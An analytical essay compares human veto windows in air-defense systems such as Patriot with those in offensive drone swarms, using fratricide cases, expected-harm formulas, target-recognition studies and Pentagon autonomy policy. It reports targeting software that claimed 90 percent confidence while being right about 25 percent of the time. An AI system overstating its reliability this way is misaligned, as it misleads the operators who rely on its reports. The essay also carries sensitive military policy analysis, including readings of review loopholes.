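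*Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025), an Air Force Times article, traces the shootdown partly to a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. It also reports that at 11:25 p.m. the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on a track that others had labeled a cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Over the next few minutes word spread that the ship might have fired on its own side, but nobody gave any orders.

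In its summary, reposted by Seawaves, the Navy blames a "lack of forceful backup" aboard the cruiser and poor cohesion across the strike group. A crew can act as a check on its captain, much as an operator does on a machine, but only if its members are willing to object. If they aren't, extra minutes are of little use. The strike group's lawyer could tell something was wrong, but that alone didn't produce an order to stop.

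Ryan's *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered* reports that, during the 2026 fighting around Iran, Central Command said Kuwaiti air defenses had mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es. Investigators instead suspect a Kuwaiti fighter pilot, according to preliminary findings that Zee News' *US-made Kuwaiti jet mistakenly shot down 3 US F-15s, finds preliminary probe* relays from the Wall Street Journal. If they are right, these losses don't bear on the veto, because a pilot who fires his own missiles isn't supervising an automatic weapon.

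### What the military changed after 2003

The U.S. military's quickest reform after White's death was to have the Air Force take over the decision to fire. Hawley worried that this was impractical against ballistic missiles, but his concern was never tested in the war. Iraq launched no more missiles that Patriot would have had to stop, and no battery fired again during the campaign, so the lack of further shootdowns that spring doesn't show that the new rule worked.

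Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a more lasting replacement for the improvised standby arrangement, a new Patriot setting called Weapon Safe. With it on, the battery doesn't fire until operators explicitly consent to engage a track. Crews therefore get the second look that commanders wanted in 2003, and an order about launchers no longer doubles as an order to shoot. Hawley calls the setting a step back from fully automated engagement.

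Weapon Safe matters to anyone who cites Patriot as a precedent. After two shootdowns, the Army used it to let crews require their consent before firing, when it could simply have lengthened the countdown. The Defense Science Board had recommended that Patriot move toward having a "man-in-the-loop", but the Army also kept automatic fire.

Other changes aimed to give crews better information. The Army added satellite radios that connect battalions with the higher headquarters responsible for identifying aircraft, and it improved the software that classifies them. The British recommended that every aircraft test its transponder with a controller after takeoff, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn the aircrew of every kind of transponder failure. The Defense Science Board also wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft and wanted the encrypted IFF system repaired, since it had performed poorly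 in exercises for years. Its members said they were puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

These measures make the system safer by reducing the number of wrong targets that reach an operator, without improving the veto itself. They may well have saved more lives than a longer countdown would have. For example, if the Tornado's transponder had replied, the battery's crew would not have needed to question the target's identification.

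Training was harder to change. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) quotes a 2003 briefing in which the Army admitted that, for 12 years, its training for the officers who control engagements had focused mainly on ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had withered. Three years later, Hawley and Mares watched a unit prepare to test new software that the Army had written largely to fix the problems of 2003. The soldiers completed their training events but didn't reach the required standard, individually or as crews.

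Hawley's team then worked with the Army's Air Defense School on a better course, in which expert operators led soldiers through repeated practice. The trial went well, and the Army let units acquire the extra training equipment. But it mostly left the teaching unchanged, although Hawley had thought the teaching mattered more than the equipment. He cites the Pentagon's chief weapons tester, J. Michael Gilmore, who concluded after a later Patriot test that the system demanded more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

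The equipment therefore improved faster than the people supervising it. Weapon Safe lets an operator withhold approval, but it doesn't help the operator judge when to do so.

### When more time helps

No documented case includes a person stopping a wrong shot within a few seconds, perhaps because such cases never become public. But the record provides no evidence that a veto works when a person has only seconds to use it, and the F/A-18 case is evidence of one that failed.

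Crews with more time to decide have also shot down the wrong aircraft. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, a friendly aircraft, had about a minute, and the captain of the *Vincennes*, which shot down a civilian airliner, had almost four. Their mistakes are easier to explain by what they knew and what their training had led them to expect than by how much time they had.

Waiting is most useful when the target's behavior will provide new evidence. The Tornado was about to change its flight path, so the missile crew only had to hold fire for the software to correct itself. Operators can also seek new evidence if there is someone to ask. In 2003, radar planes were tracking friendly aircraft and could in theory have warned the batteries, but the communications between them were poor or missing. The captain of the *Vincennes* didn't need new evidence, because the correct altitude was already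 available on his ship.

A parked truck is a harder case than the Tornado. It doesn't change course, so an operator who watches it for another minute may learn nothing. The drones would have to look from a different angle, or the operator would have to consult a source that doesn't depend on the swarm. A ten-second countdown leaves hardly any time for either. But waiting doesn't endanger the operator, so an army could train its operators to use a longer window, which the U.S. Army had not done in 2003.

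## What a mistaken strike or a missed target costs

Extra time gives an operator a better chance of catching a mistake, but it also gives the target time to escape or to strike. How much time to allow therefore depends on the harm a mistaken strike would do and the harm a missed target would do. Both harms differ between air defense and an attack on a road.

| | Interceptor guarding a ship or base | Swarm attacking along a road |
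|---|---|---|
| What it usually hits | Missiles, shells and drones with nobody aboard | Vehicles and people |
| Where | Airspace that radars watch and commanders try to keep clear | Roads, towns and fields that civilians also use |
| A wrong engagement | Often wastes ammunition, but may destroy a friendly or civilian aircraft | May kill people in a civilian vehicle and others nearby |
| Holding fire on a real target | The ship or base may take a hit | The truck survives, and the drones may find it again |

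Holding fire can be a deadly mistake in air defense. In January 2024 an enemy drone struck Tower 22, a U.S. outpost in Jordan, and killed American troops. *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) relayed preliminary reports that the defenders may have mistaken it for an American drone returning to base. If so, holding fire led to deaths, while mistakenly shooting down a friendly drone would have destroyed an aircraft with no crew.

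### How sure to be before firing

Let p be the chance that a target is valid, meaning that it is what the attacker believes it to be and is lawful to hit. Let F be the harm of a wrong engagement and H the harm of not engaging a valid target. Firing leads to an expected harm of (1 − p) × F, and holding fire leads to p × H. Firing is the better choice when

p × H > (1 − p) × F

which is the same as

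p > F ÷ (F + H)

Suppose F is 20 in both settings, while H is 100 for a missile heading for a ship and 5 for a parked truck. The ship should then fire when p is above 0.17, but the drones should strike only when p is above 0.8. These numbers are illustrative, and only the ratio of F to H matters. An F of 20 is probably too high for a gun over open sea, where the mistaken target may be only a false radar track, but using the same F in both settings isolates the effect of H.

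A ship's crew can therefore reasonably fire at something that probably isn't a missile. If a drone swarm attacking vehicles on a road required no more certainty than the ship's crew, it could hit five wrong vehicles for every right one.

### When to wait

The threshold compares firing now with never firing, but an attacker can often wait and then decide. Suppose the weapon fires at the end of the wait unless the operator has caught an error. Waiting prevents harm if the target is invalid and the extra time allows the operator to notice. It does harm if the target is valid and the delay lets it escape. Waiting is better when

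(1 − p) × (added chance of catching an error) × F > p × (added chance of losing the target) × H

If p = 0.9, F = 20 and a 60-second wait lets the operator catch 40 percent of errors, the left side is 0.1 × 0.4 × 20 = 0.8 in both settings. These numbers are also illustrative.

If parked trucks stay for ten minutes on average and leave at random, 9.5 percent of them will leave during a 60-second wait. With H at 5, the right side is 0.9 × 0.095 × 5 = 0.43, so the drones should wait. The missile is certain to hit the ship within the minute, so with H at 100 the right side is 0.9 × 1 × 100 = 90, and the ship should fire.

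When p is 0.9, the drones exceed the 0.8 threshold for a strike, so an attacker can be sure enough to strike and still do better by taking another minute first.

The result for the truck is not very robust, though. If the other numbers stay the same, a change in any one of them can reverse it:

| Number | Starting value | The drones should strike without waiting if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the target is valid (p) | 0.9 | Above 0.94 |
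| Harm of a wrong strike (F) | 20 | Below 10.7 |
| Harm of missing a valid target (H) | 5 | Above 9.4 |
| Errors caught by waiting | 40% | Below 21% |
| Targets lost by waiting | 9.5% | Above 18%, as when targets stay about five minutes on average |

The share of errors caught is the hardest of these to estimate, since even Patriot's catch rate is unknown.

Operators can also veto correct strikes. If the extra minute leads the operator to stop 10 percent of the remaining correct strikes, the right side rises from 0.43 to 0.83, and waiting is no longer better. Anyone testing a veto should therefore count the correct strikes that operators stop as well as the wrong ones.

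The defensive result depends on the missile being close. A Patriot crew tracking a high-flying aircraft minutes away may be able to wait 60 seconds with almost no risk of losing the shot. Even with H at 100, the crew should wait if waiting adds less than 0.9 percentage points to the chance of losing the shot.

### Debris, airliners and launchers

#### Falling debris

Even when the missile is real, debris from shooting it down can kill people. Times of Oman's *Debris from intercepted missile kills two in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported that the United Arab Emirates had intercepted 357 ballistic missiles, 15 cruise missiles and 1,815 drones from Iran by March 26, in the war that began on February 28, 2026. It attributed 11 deaths to debris. MEED's *One killed and one injured in drone attacks on the UAE* (2026) counted 12 deaths from the attacks by April 1 and attributed most of them to debris.

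Even if debris caused all 11, that is about one death per 200 interceptions. Better identification wouldn't have prevented these deaths, because the targets were real. A veto wouldn't have helped much either, since stopping the shot would have let the missile through.

Debris adds a small harm, D, to every shot, so the threshold becomes (F + D) ÷ (F + H). If one unit of harm is one death, D is about 0.005 by the Emirati figures, which barely changes the result. But when a rocket is heading for an empty field, H is close to zero and even a small D makes it better not to fire, which is another reason for Iron Dome to ignore such rockets.

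#### Airliners

An F of 20 is far too low if the mistaken target could be an airliner. Iran Air Flight 655 carried 290 people. With F at 290 and H still at 100, the threshold rises from 0.17 to 0.74, close to the threshold for the parked truck.

The case for firing quickly in air defense therefore depends on keeping airliners away from the weapon or knowing where they are. Hawley calls Patriot's engagement software "brittle", meaning it can't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations, and a civilian flight near a battery can create such a situation. With F at 290 and p at 0.9, a wait that catches 40 percent of errors is worthwhile unless it raises the chance of losing the shot by more than about 13 percentage points.

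#### A launcher aimed at a city

When a swarm finds a missile launcher about to fire on a city, the harms of a mistaken strike and a missed target are similar to those the ship faces. With H at 100 and a 9.5 percent chance of losing the target, waiting adds 8.6 to the expected harm and prevents only 0.8, so the drones should strike at once.

But the attacker may not know whether the launcher is about to fire. Suppose H is 100 if it is and 5 if it isn't. Once the chance of an imminent launch reaches about 5 percent, the average H passes 9.4 and waiting is no longer better. Air defenses around the city would lower H, but even if they stopped four missiles out of five, H for an imminent launch would still be 20.

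This is a valid argument for short windows against launchers, but it is easy to abuse, because an attacker can claim a 5 percent chance of a launch for almost any launcher. With H at 100, the first formula would also allow a strike on a truck with only a 17 percent chance of being a launcher, so five out of six such strikes could hit something else.

The law of armed conflict doesn't allow that kind of trade so easily, because it presumes civilian status when there is doubt. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, accept that soldiers may sometimes attack despite some doubt. They argue that the certainty required depends on the situation and decline to name a threshold. The formula is useful for comparing air defense with attack, but an army using it near civilians would also need a minimum value of p that applies regardless of H.

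### How well software identifies ground targets

Both formulas need a value for p, which a drone has to estimate from a parked truck's appearance.

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that the range at which drones recognize targets has grown from 300 meters to an average of 1 kilometer in combat. At 20 meters per second, that gives an operator up to 50 seconds before the drone arrives. The paper also says the software can recognize targets despite decoys and camouflage that can deceive people, but that the models need constant new battlefield data to stay accurate.

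Kirichenko (2025) writes that AI raised the strike accuracy of small piloted drones from 30–50 percent to around 80 percent. These figures measure how often the drones hit a target, not how accurately they identify one.

Six of seven manufacturers passed Ukraine's September 2026 tests of automatic guidance by hitting a moving armored vehicle at least twice in three attempts, according to *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*. The published criteria didn't require the drones to tell a military vehicle from a civilian one, so passing the tests isn't evidence about p.

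The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July shows why p can't simply mean the chance that an object matches what the software looks for. ČT24's *Ruský dron řízený AI zabil tři civilisty* reports that the drone's developers had trained it to recognize several kinds of civilian object, including fuel tanks and petrol stations. Even if it had recognized every object correctly, it would still have flown toward a civilian site. Checking the software's accuracy wouldn't have caught the problem, because someone had chosen those categories before launch.

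#### Tests on unfamiliar images

Software also does worse in places that differ from its training images. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available detectors on military footage they had not been trained on. The best detector scored about 27 out of 100 on aerial images in average precision, which rewards finding objects and penalizes false alarms. Under a stricter version of the measure, none reached 10 on small objects in aerial images.

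These scores probably understate what a military product can do. The detectors were trained mostly on civilian photographs, and some lost points for drawing a box around a tank but leaving out its gun barrel. But the test was also easier than a real strike in one way. It merged military and civilian vehicles into a single class, so the software only had to find a vehicle, while an attacker also needs to know whose it is.

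Images from the new area can close part of the gap. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) used such images in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* to raise a vehicle detector's scores 4 to 23 percent above those of a detector trained only on images from the original area. An army would have to gather these images before an attack and keep gathering them as seasons and camouflage change.

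#### Confidence that is too high

Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) cites Pentagon data published in 2024 on Maven, the department's AI system for finding targets. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 percent. Newer versions may do better.

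The same article describes an experimental Air Force targeting program that in 2021 was right about 25 percent of the time while reporting 90 percent confidence. If that accuracy is a fair estimate of p, an attacker who believed the 90 percent would think p was above the 0.8 threshold when it was actually about 0.25. The ship's crew would still be right to fire, because 0.25 is above their threshold of 0.17. Overconfident software is therefore much more dangerous in a swarm than in a ship's gun, under these illustrative costs.

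Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting picks up less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. He thinks it works well in large offensives where targets are in the open. Missing a hidden tank is a different error from striking a civilian car, and his company still leaves the final strike to an operator to protect civilians.

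#### People make mistakes too

Humans also make targeting errors. On February 28, 2026, an American cruise missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base. UN and Iranian officials say it killed at least 168 people. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed analysts who had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school. Albergotti suggests that AI would have been less likely to make this error.

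Military experts told him that reviewers would normally have checked the target again in the last day or two before the strike. If they did, they had thousands of times longer than a ten-second veto window and still missed the mistake because their information was out of date. In the waiting formula, even a 24-hour wait can add nothing to the chance of catching an error if the operator learns nothing new. F can also be far higher than 20. With F at 168, the death toll from this strike, and H at 5, an attacker would need to be 97 percent sure.

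AI would not necessarily reduce such harm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, November 2026) found no evidence that the U.S. military's early use of AI targeting in Somalia had reduced harm there.

### One error across a swarm

If every drone in a swarm runs the same software, they are likely to make the same mistakes. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) tested how this could happen with a neural network trained to tell apart 40 types of civilian vehicle in radar images. The training images came from two simple landscapes. The network was right 96.8 percent of the time on new images from those landscapes, but only 22.8 percent of the time on images from three more cluttered ones.

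Shaya then hid everything except the vehicle and retrained the network. Its accuracy in the new landscapes rose to 30.8 percent, so the background had been causing errors. Another network, pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, relied on the background even more and did no better in the new landscapes.

The study is a preprint by one author, and choosing among 40 types is harder than separating military trucks from civilian ones. Drones also often use cameras instead of radar. But the landscape caused the errors, and every drone above the same road would fly over the same landscape.

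The obvious remedy is to have a second drone confirm the first one's answer. Suppose that 10 of 100 vehicles on a road are military, and that the software flags 90 percent of the military vehicles and 10 percent of the civilian ones. One drone then flags 9 military and 9 civilian vehicles, so p is only 0.5. The benefit of a second drone depends on whether its errors are independent:

| Second drone's answer | Military vehicles flagged twice | Civilian vehicles flagged twice | p |
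|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first | 8.1 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Repeats the first half the time | 8.6 | 5.0 | 0.63 |
| Always repeats the first | 9 | 9 | 0.50 |

Only the independent answer raises p above the 0.8 threshold. An operator who sees two drones agree can't tell from the screen which row applies, and the agreement may make a wrong target look more certain.

Sending the second drone to look from another direction makes its answer more independent but may also make it less accurate. When Shaya tested the network on images taken from a steeper or shallower angle than any in its training, accuracy averaged 57 percent at a difference of 15 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees. The network did worst on vehicle types that had no training images at the new angle when most other types did, and it usually mislabeled them as one of those other types. A swarm trained thoroughly on military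 trucks and poorly on local delivery vans could likewise label the vans as trucks.

The way a swarm combines its drones' readings can also spread an error. Oktenli points out in the Lieber Institute article that when one drone leads and the rest follow, misleading the leader misleads every follower. Requiring each drone to meet its own threshold avoids this, but it gives little protection if all the drones misread the scene in the same way.

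Shared errors don't change the average number of wrong strikes. If p is 0.9 and a swarm makes ten strikes, one will be wrong on average. With independent errors, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten rely on a single identification, the chance is one in ten. An attacker who could tolerate an occasional wrong strike might not tolerate ten at once on a convoy of buses.

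But a shared error also gives the operator a better chance to prevent harm, since one veto could stop all ten strikes. A single veto can do this only if the swarm's designers make it apply to every strike based on the same identification. If each veto stops just one drone, an operator who recognizes the buses still has to veto nine more strikes before the countdowns run out.

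## What law and policy allow in defense and in attack

Pentagon policy treats a strike on a road differently from a shot at an incoming missile, mainly in who has to approve the weapon. Neither that policy nor the law of armed conflict sets a minimum length for a veto window. A rule could require more certainty and more time for strikes on roads if they call for more of both than missile defense does.

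### The exemption for defensive weapons

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons with autonomous functions to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), American officials mean "appropriate" to be flexible, and human judgment covers decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but doesn't require manual control. A commander who sends a swarm to a particular road for an hour therefore exercises some judgment in this sense, even if nobody reviews the individual strikes. Whether that meets the directive's standard depends on the case.

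Autonomous weapons also generally need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from this senior review. The exemption closest to Phalanx and Patriot covers a weapon that meets all of these conditions:

- An operator supervises it and can stop its engagements.
- It selects and engages materiel, meaning equipment, and not people.
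- It provides local defense.
- It intercepts attacks that are time-critical or that come in numbers large enough to saturate the defense.
- It protects an installation with people in it, or a ship, vehicle or aircraft with people aboard.

Phalanx in automatic mode meets all five conditions when it guards a ship against missiles, and so does Patriot when it defends a base against ballistic missiles. A drone swarm searching for trucks along a road fails at least the last three. Weapons that qualify still need testing, a legal review and a design that allows appropriate human judgment.

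The conditions resemble Scharre's reasons for accepting supervised defenses, which is unsurprising because he led the group that drafted the original directive. Convenience may also have influenced them. Phalanx and Patriot had been in service for decades by 2012, and few officials would have wanted to put them through a new approval process.

#### People as targets

The 2012 version of the exemption excluded weapons that select humans as targets, and the 2023 version allows only materiel targets. Neither version bans autonomous weapons that target people, so senior officials could still approve one.

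The directive doesn't specify whether a truck or an aircraft with people inside counts as materiel. If it does, a Patriot battery in automatic mode can fire at a piloted aircraft under the exemption. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require a person to approve that shot.

#### Defending drones

In 2023 the Pentagon added an exemption for supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations, again against materiel only. A supervised drone that shoots down a missile aimed at an attacking swarm would qualify. A supervised drone that protects a helicopter full of soldiers during a raid would also qualify, under the exemption for platforms with people aboard. Both exemptions depend on what the weapon does, not on whether the wider mission is an attack, and the argument from necessity supports the same conclusion.

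The policy applies even to defending a drone with no one aboard. Nobody dies if an enemy missile hits that drone, so an emergency threatening human life can't be the only reason for the policy.

This newer exemption also leaves out the words about local defense and about intercepting time-critical or saturation attacks. A commander could try to read it as covering a strike on an air defense battery that threatens the drones, since destroying the battery defends them. That reading would let a swarm hunt air defenses without senior review. This seems to go well past the exemption's purpose, but the wording doesn't clearly rule it out.

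#### What counts as supervision

The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operators can intervene and end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". It doesn't specify how much time operators must have to intervene. It also doesn't clearly require that they be able to stop each shot, so a designer could argue that an operator who halts a swarm after its first wrong strike has prevented unacceptable damage.

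This standard is sensible for a gun firing over open water, because a burst fired at a false radar track usually hits nothing. Over a road, the first mistaken strike could hit a bus.

### What an offensive swarm has to pass

The directive doesn't forbid a swarm that attacks unless someone vetoes the strike. The Congressional Research Service makes the same point about autonomous weapons in general and notes that many news reports have claimed otherwise. The directive's requirements for such a swarm depend on how it gets its targets.

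A weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a particular model of tank is not. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review as long as they have no autonomous mode.

| How the swarm works | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| A person picks a particular convoy and the drones divide its vehicles among themselves | No |
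| Software proposes targets, and the drones attack only those an operator approves | No |
| The same swarm, with a second setting in which it attacks unless vetoed | Yes |
| The swarm searches a road for military trucks and attacks unless vetoed | Yes |
| The swarm searches for soldiers on foot and attacks unless vetoed | Yes |
| Supervised drones intercept other drones attacking a base with people in it | No |

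The rules therefore encourage manufacturers to build swarms that wait for human approval, because a manufacturer can avoid the senior review by leaving out the setting that lets a swarm act without approval.

Adding a veto doesn't take a swarm out of the autonomous category, because the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon expressly includes weapons that an operator can override. The Congressional Research Service contrasts lethal autonomous weapons with weapons that a human supervises, which could suggest otherwise for a swarm with a veto countdown.

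#### The review itself

The undersecretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The undersecretary for research and engineering joins them for the review before development, and the undersecretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the review before fielding. In 2026 the undersecretary for research and engineering was Emil Michael, an advocate of wider military autonomy who had pressed Anthropic over missile defense. He was one of the three officials who would have to approve a swarm's development.

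Several of the things they have to verify bear on a veto:

- The swarm finishes its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise breaks off or asks the operator for input.
- Its design and the plan for using it account for risks to people and objects that aren't targets.
- Trained operators can readily understand the displays and can see what the system is doing.
- Tests under realistic conditions, with an enemy trying to interfere, support confidence in it.
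- After fielding, someone monitors changes in its surroundings or its data that could cause failures.

The standard for displays calls for them to show clearly which actions the operator must take and which the system will take by itself. That would have mattered in 2003, when the officer who ordered Patriot launchers to "ready" apparently didn't realize that the next step was automatic.

Reviewers could ask for a minimum window, a cap on simultaneous strikes and a measured catch rate as part of appropriate judgment, but the directive doesn't require them to.

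#### How often officials have used it

Little public evidence shows how the reviewers apply these standards. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. Breaking Defense reported a Pentagon spokesperson's 2019 statement that no weapon had yet needed it. When civil society groups asked in January 2023 whether that had changed, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons.

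The Pentagon may have had no weapon that required review, or program managers may have designed their weapons to avoid it. No public decision shows what length of veto window reviewers would accept in an attack. Congress may know more, since a law now requires the Pentagon to report annually to the defense committees through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need, though another recent law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about each waiver. The second approval is required only before fielding, which means operational use, so tests, exercises and experiments don't need it. A company can therefore demonstrate a supervised swarm strike on a test range before senior officials decide whether soldiers may use it.

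The directive bars commanders from using or modifying an exempt weapon outside the exemption without specific approval. A unit with interceptor drones that guard a base under a human veto, for example, would need that approval before sending them down a road to look for trucks to attack.

#### What the exemption implies

The Pentagon treated supervised defense against incoming attacks as familiar or urgent enough for ordinary approval channels, so it exempted it from additional review. The exemption doesn't cover supervised attacks, including those by drone swarms, but it doesn't ban them either. The Pentagon could still approve a swarm through that review.

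Before a swarm is fielded, reviewers must verify, among other things, that it has a monitoring regime, but the value of the review depends on the follow-up. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report for which the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects. Officials on three of the projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The office that teaches the Pentagon's AI guidelines had filled three of its ten authorized positions as of February. This is weak evidence about swarms in particular, because some projects were at an early stage and the sample included tools that aren't weapons.

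### The 2026 revision

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and ordered a yearly review afterward. No revised directive had become public by early December, so there is no public evidence on whether the defensive exemption has changed.

The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a revision without publishing it. It must notify the defense committees of any change within 30 days, so some members of Congress could know of a revision that the public hasn't seen. Trump also ordered a classified annex to the memorandum, which could contain separate rules.

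Neither the memorandum nor the White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, specifies any change to the exemption or to the senior review. The memorandum does hint at a looser policy. It calls for eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and says military AI should be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. That requirement is looser than a veto, since someone who learns of a wrong strike an hour later and then fixes the software has arguably taken corrective action. But the memorandum also criticizes competitors for neglecting "appropriate human oversight", so it doesn't read as a call to drop oversight altogether.

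The Pentagon could loosen the rules for swarms by changing its definitions, without touching the exemption. If a revision let "specific target group" include every military truck on a road, a swarm searching for those trucks would count as semi-autonomous and skip the senior review. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions instead of replacing them.

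#### Objections in Congress

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona sent Defense Secretary Hegseth six questions and requested answers by June 26 (Gallego, 2026). He asked how a revised directive would prevent friendly fire, what would protect civilians in host countries, and whether allies knew about autonomous weapons on their territory. He also asked about any change that would limit the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment, but he did not mention the defensive exemption or a minimum veto window in any of the questions.

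His most distinctive worry is that an enemy might deliberately trigger a mistake. If an American swarm killed civilians in a country that hosts American bases, that country might close the bases or its airspace, so an adversary would have a reason to fool the software. In the earlier formulas, this raises F, the harm of a wrong strike, and may lower p, the chance that a target is valid. Air defenses face the same threat, but a swarm that searches populated areas gives an enemy many more chances to cause such an error.

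NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported the following week that Hegseth's office hadn't replied. A Defense Department official told the outlet that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that engages without further input from an operator, so it doesn't support the official's statement if "in the loop" means approving each engagement. The statement could be true if the official meant that a person always switches the weapon on.

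Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 rewrite, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, and that Congress has an opportunity to write into law the human role in decisions about force.

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would turn the directive's review into law, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The bill would require supervision by human operators, a way to intervene or end an engagement, and records of how the weapon selected its targets. It would also set up a database of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. If the near misses included wrong engagements that operators stopped, the database could supply the number missing from Patriot's catch rate, though only for weapons covered from now on.

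The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon, and Liang was unsure whether the Senate rules would win final passage. The Senate text would also rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration proposed to cut by two-thirds. Like the directive, it apparently does not specify how many seconds "appropriate" judgment requires.

#### The targeting doctrine

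Directive 3000.09 specifies which weapons need senior approval, while the doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 covers how the armed forces choose and strike targets. According to the Bloomberg report published by NDTV, the doctrine's new chapter on the future describes AI starting actions while humans monitor them. It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

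Schmitt and Thurnher made this argument in 2013, and it now appears in official doctrine, but as a prediction. If the AI starts an attack, the weapon is autonomous under the directive and still needs the senior review unless an exemption applies. The doctrine also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them. An appendix warns that automation doesn't replace human thinking. The doctrine is therefore good evidence that planners expect humans to monitor actions instead of starting them in some operations, but poor evidence that anyone has authorized this for swarms.

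#### Faster approval for counter-drone weapons

The clearest recent loosening of policy is in defense. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 28, 2026 memo on weapons that stop drones. Under the memo, lawyers should finish reviewing such a weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Officials can grant interim approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk, and commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. The Pentagon had issued a corrected copy by November 10, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

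Weighing delay against error makes sense when a late shot can let a drone hit a barracks. The department said the memo doesn't change the rules for using counter-drone weapons, so it speeds up their arrival and leaves any veto window as it was. It still widens the gap between defense and attack, because an interceptor can now get its approvals in weeks, while a swarm that searches for targets needs approval from three senior officials twice, unless the unseen revision has changed that.

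### Feasible precautions

The law of armed conflict contains no exemption like the Pentagon's. Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in ...". The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, though it accepts that attackers must take feasible precautions to protect civilians.

People who cite Phalanx tend to overlook that the article applies the treaty's rules on protecting civilians to fighting that may affect civilians on land. For operations at sea or in the air, Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions", which the Red Cross's commentary describes as a little less demanding than feasible precautions. The milder wording therefore largely covers a gun firing at a missile far from shore, but not a strike on a road.

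For attacks that may affect civilians on land, Article 57 imposes several duties:

- People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military.
- They must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, so as to avoid or at least minimize harm to civilians.
- The attack must stop if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military, or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

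Many states understand "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. If a swarm's ten-second countdown gives the operator no time to check a truck, it is unclear whether the check was unfeasible in itself or only because the attacker chose such a short countdown.

#### The case that it can be unfeasible

A lawyer defending the attacker would begin with the circumstances at the time, arguing that the operator had only ten seconds and that the law doesn't require the impossible. Military considerations count too, and a longer window may expose the drones to fire or let the target escape.

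Attackers also often give up time for good reasons. A pilot who flies high to avoid being shot down sees less of the ground, and a commander who wants surprise may skip the warning that Article 57 otherwise requires. If every such choice were a breach, most modern warfare would be unlawful.

A NATO strike on April 12, 1999, supports this view. An aircraft fired a guided bomb at a railway bridge in Grdelica, Serbia, and a passenger train arrived while the bomb was in flight. That bomb and a second one both hit the train, and at least ten people died. A committee that reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal concluded in 2000 that the person guiding the first bomb probably had less than seven or eight seconds to react. It recommended against an investigation, although its members disagreed about whether firing the second bomb was reckless.

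The window at Grdelica was shorter than the swarm's ten seconds, and NATO had chosen a weapon it could release from a distance. But a person had already picked the bridge, which the committee accepted as a military target, so the seconds were a last chance to notice a change, much as they are for a Switchblade operator. The committee was also deciding whether to pursue individuals for crimes, which requires more than showing that a military could have been more careful.

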